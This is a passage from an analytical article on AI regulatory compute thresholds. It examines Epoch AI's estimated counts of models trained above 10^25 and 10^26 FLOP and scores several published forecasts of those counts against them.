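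Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, raised a more basic objection in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questioned whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete.

Some of the evidence Erben and colleagues present supports her view. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% through specialised fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original training compute. A model can therefore improve substantially on a test without coming noticeably closer to a compute threshold, although this is a single test and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

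Heim and Koessler agree that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They reply that Hooker overlooks that it is meant only as a first filter, and that any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold.

That reply works only if regulators adjust the threshold. The European threshold dates from 2023. By 2025 Heim himself had joined the call to raise it, but the Commission had still not committed to doing so by April 2026.

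## The forecasts compared with the models counted

Epoch AI compiled the most careful public list of models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. It has 33 models from 12 developers, and Epoch AI puts two of the models above 10^26 FLOP. Both model counts depend heavily on estimates, because most developers of the largest models don't publish their training compute.

### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI first looked for candidate models in recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To find lesser-known developers, it checked leaderboards for benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra became a candidate.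 For Chinese leaderboards, Epoch AI used a lower bar, based on the scores of models known to have been trained with just under 10^25 operations.

It then estimates each candidate's compute from design details or hardware if the developer has published them, and otherwise from whatever else is public. For Mistral Large, it combined the known cost of training with a cloud company's rental price for chips. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had little more than Anthropic's comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so its compute estimate ranges from 1.1 x 10^25 to 1.0 x 10^26.

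When even that is missing, Epoch AI infers the compute of a language model from its benchmark scores:

1. It collects the scores of models with known compute. It leaves out models less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, because newer models score higher for the same compute.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. It reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median.

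Epoch AI tested this by hiding the known compute figures of some models and then estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 x 10^24 FLOP, was estimated at 1.5 x 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold. A Llama 3 model that used 6.3 x 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2.0 x 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the threshold, was also estimated to be above it. In this small test, the method wrongly placed some models above the threshold but missed none.

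Benchmark scores can't be used to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which score higher partly because they compute for longer when answering. Epoch AI judged these models by the chips their developers had and the models they were probably built on. It compared video generators with Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 produced better video and came from companies with plenty of chips, so Epoch AI put them above the threshold.

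Each model gets a grade of high precision, low precision or speculative. Epoch AI uses similar grades in its wider database, with error limits of a factor of 3, 10 or 30 in either direction.

### The 33 models

| Developer | Models above 10^25 | High precision | Low precision | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
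| Meta | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia | 1 each | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Aramco | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **33** | **9** | **14** | **10** |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies that matter most to a regulator, trained 19 of the 33 models. Epoch AI has no high-precision estimate of training compute for any of those 19, so the count is least certain for these companies.

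Seven of the developers are American and three are Chinese (Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei). The other two are the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. A few start-ups had reached the threshold by mid-2025, as Heim and Koessler expected, but no university had.

The count of twelve developers also fits an assumption behind the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that helps developers comply with the AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

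Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but could not rule them out. Adding all of them to the count gives 55 models, while leaving out the speculative ones gives 23. Eight of the low-precision estimates are at most 2.2 x 10^25, so an average error for benchmark estimates could put those models below the threshold. Inflection-2.5 is on the list only because Epoch AI assumed that it used at least 10^25, since it beat Inflection-2, which had used that much. Its developer said that it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 x 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.

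The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, which would put it above the threshold even if the estimate were three times too high. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, with a speculative estimate of 1.5 x 10^26. Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably between 5 x 10^25 and 2 x 10^26. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26, so Opus 4 is about as likely to have crossed the threshold as not. Estimates had already put two models above 10^26 in April 2025, before Opus 4 came out, so the second of those must have been a different model.

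Epoch AI doesn't list fine-tuned versions of a model separately, but its list and forecast may differ in how they treat reasoning models. The list has separate entries for o1 and o3, which OpenAI probably built on models at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built them on GPT-4o itself, the forecast's rule would leave both out, just as Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

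### After mid-2025

No reliable public count exists for the end of 2025 or for late 2026. Epoch AI's page still had the mid-2025 list in late November 2026, so a figure of "over 30 models" in a 2026 article probably dates from 2025.

Epoch AI's downloadable database is more current. A March 2026 copy on DataHub, a data-sharing site, has one column for models estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP and another for models that may be above it. A count based on this data must exclude models built on another model in the database, or variants will inflate the total. Epoch AI says it usually adds major models within two weeks of their release, but it can estimate a model's compute only if there is enough information from the developer or about the model's performance.

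Training compute became harder to estimate in 2025. Of the 33 models counted, 21 were released by the end of 2024, and only three of those have speculative estimates, compared with seven of the 12 released in 2025.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still identified xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, too late for the list. Adding it gives 34 models above 10^25 FLOP and three above 10^26. But if xAI built it on the same base model as Grok-3, the two would count as one model under the forecast's rule.

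The European Commission should know more than Epoch AI, because developers have to notify it of their systemic-risk models. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office has received information from the developers of the most advanced models since 2025. The document does not give the number of models, and the public list that the AI Act requires does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

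The closest figure to an official count is the number of companies that received the AI Office's first formal requests for information. The office sent them on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received them. The requests went to developers of general-purpose models of any size, so many of those companies may have no model above 10^25.

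Even an official count of notifications would be hard to compare with Epoch AI's list, because nearly all of the 33 models came out before August 2025 and so have the European Commission's later deadline of August 2027.

### The July 2024 baseline

Thirteen of the 33 models were already out at the start of July 2024:

- **From 2023:** GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.
- **From the first half of 2024:** GLM-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Aramco's Metabrain, Claude 3 Opus, Inflection-2.5, GPT-4o, Nemotron-4 340B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

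Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 followed in late July, bringing the count to 15. That total excludes Sora, which OpenAI announced in February 2024 but released in December, and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which went on sale in May and had several updates that year.

Heim and Koessler's loose count, read generously, comes to about ten, so it was a little low.

The main reason is missing data. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that Epoch AI's database that spring had 81 models with confirmed compute above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it but lacked the details needed to confirm it. Claude 3 was among those without a compute figure. Five of the 13 models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, now have estimates that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores. Inflection-2 is still the only one of the 13 whose developer directly reported a figure.

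Heim and Koessler were right about the 10^26 threshold. None of the models released by the end of July 2024 has an estimated training compute above 5 x 10^25 FLOP.

### The fourfold trend

When Heim and Koessler wrote their paper, the record for training compute was 5 x 10^25 FLOP, set by Gemini Ultra in December 2023. At fourfold growth a year, the record would double in six months and reach 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024. Rahman and colleagues also expected the top models to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 at that rate.

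No model with a numerical compute estimate exceeded Gemini Ultra for the next 14 months. Grok-3 then raised the record about ninefold. It crossed the threshold about eight months later than the trend implied, but it used nearly twice the 2.5 x 10^26 FLOP that the trend gives for its release date, February 2025.

Some of the delay is the gap between training a model and releasing it. In a steady 100-day run, the starting length in Epoch AI's forecast, Grok-3 would have passed 10^26 FLOP after about 22 days. Even if xAI had finished training on the day of release, the model would have passed that threshold around the start of December 2024, so the prediction of a crossing in 2024 was probably right for training and wrong for release.

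The growth rate also depends on the starting model. Record training compute grew 6.7x a year from Gemini Ultra to Grok-3, but 5.0x a year when measured from GPT-4, which used 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. Epoch AI's newer estimate for frontier language models is also about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Heim and Koessler's assumption of fourfold growth is at the bottom of that interval, so it was slightly low.

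Publicly known training runs have fallen behind the trend since Grok 4. Fourfold growth a year from Gemini Ultra gives about 4.5 x 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, very close to Grok 4. The same growth gives 2.3 x 10^27 FLOP for September 2026, when Grok 4 was still the largest known run. Rahman and colleagues had expected the top models by 2026 to be over 1,000 times larger than a 10^24 FLOP model, or above 10^27 FLOP, but the largest known run is 500 times larger.

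This could mean that developers stopped scaling up or that they stopped disclosing. Reduced disclosure appears to be at least part of the reason, judging by the available hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, that many chips would perform 2.4 x 10^27 operations in 100 days, almost exactly what the trend implies. They would pass 10^26 in about four days. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic has ever used the whole site for one training run.

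### The three forecasts of 2025

The table compares each forecast with the most recent dated count. The forecast dates at the end of 2026 and the start of 2027 have not yet arrived.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median and range | Last count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2024 | 23 | 24 | One too low |
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 | 25 to 2,007 across all three dates | 33 in mid-2025, 34 with Grok 4 | Inside, near the bottom |
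| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | January and August 2026 | Same range | None since | Can't be scored |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | 10 | 2 in mid-2025, 3 with Grok 4 | Can't be scored |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 33 in mid-2025, 34 with Grok 4 | Not yet due |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 in mid-2025, 3 with Grok 4 | Not yet due |
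| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) | 2 in mid-2025, 3 with Grok 4 | Not yet due |

The count of models above 10^25 was almost certain to fall within the range forecast by Erben and colleagues. Estimates had already put about 30 models above that threshold by April 2025, six months before the study came out, so the count could have left the range only by passing the upper limit of 2,007. The lower limit is a little more informative, because without the ten speculative models the mid-2025 count would be 23, just below it.

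Kumar and Manning's figure for 2024 was off by only one model, partly because they made it after the year had ended. Mid-2025 is a slightly better test. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 77 at the end of 2026 would give about 31 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI listed 33. This interpolation covers only six months, so a large error was unlikely.

The count above 10^25 rose from 13 to 33 in the year to mid-2025. Continuing at that pace gives a rough projection of 63 at the end of 2026, which is below Kumar and Manning's median but well inside their interval of 51 to 119. The count would end up below 51 only if the pace fell to less than 12 models a year, which seems unlikely given the tens of imminent crossings that Bertuzzi reported in April 2026. For the count to end up above 119, the pace would have to nearly triple.

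Epoch AI's forecast at 10^26 was harder to meet. For it to be right, about eight more models had to cross that threshold in the second half of 2025, but only one had clearly crossed it in the first half. Without a count for the end of 2025, it isn't known whether that many did.

A low count would also be inconclusive, because compute estimates are missing for many models. In 2023, Epoch AI had estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable models that involved a new training run. If the same share applied above 10^26, the database would show about six of every ten models that had crossed the threshold. The count is just as uncertain at the lower threshold, where the mid-2025 figure could be anywhere from 23 to 55. The top of that range is 2.4 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026.

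Missing disclosures can only lower a count, so a future count above a forecast's range would be good evidence that the forecast was too low, unless the count relied on benchmark estimates that were too high. A count below the range would show that the forecast was too high only if most of the large developers had published their compute.
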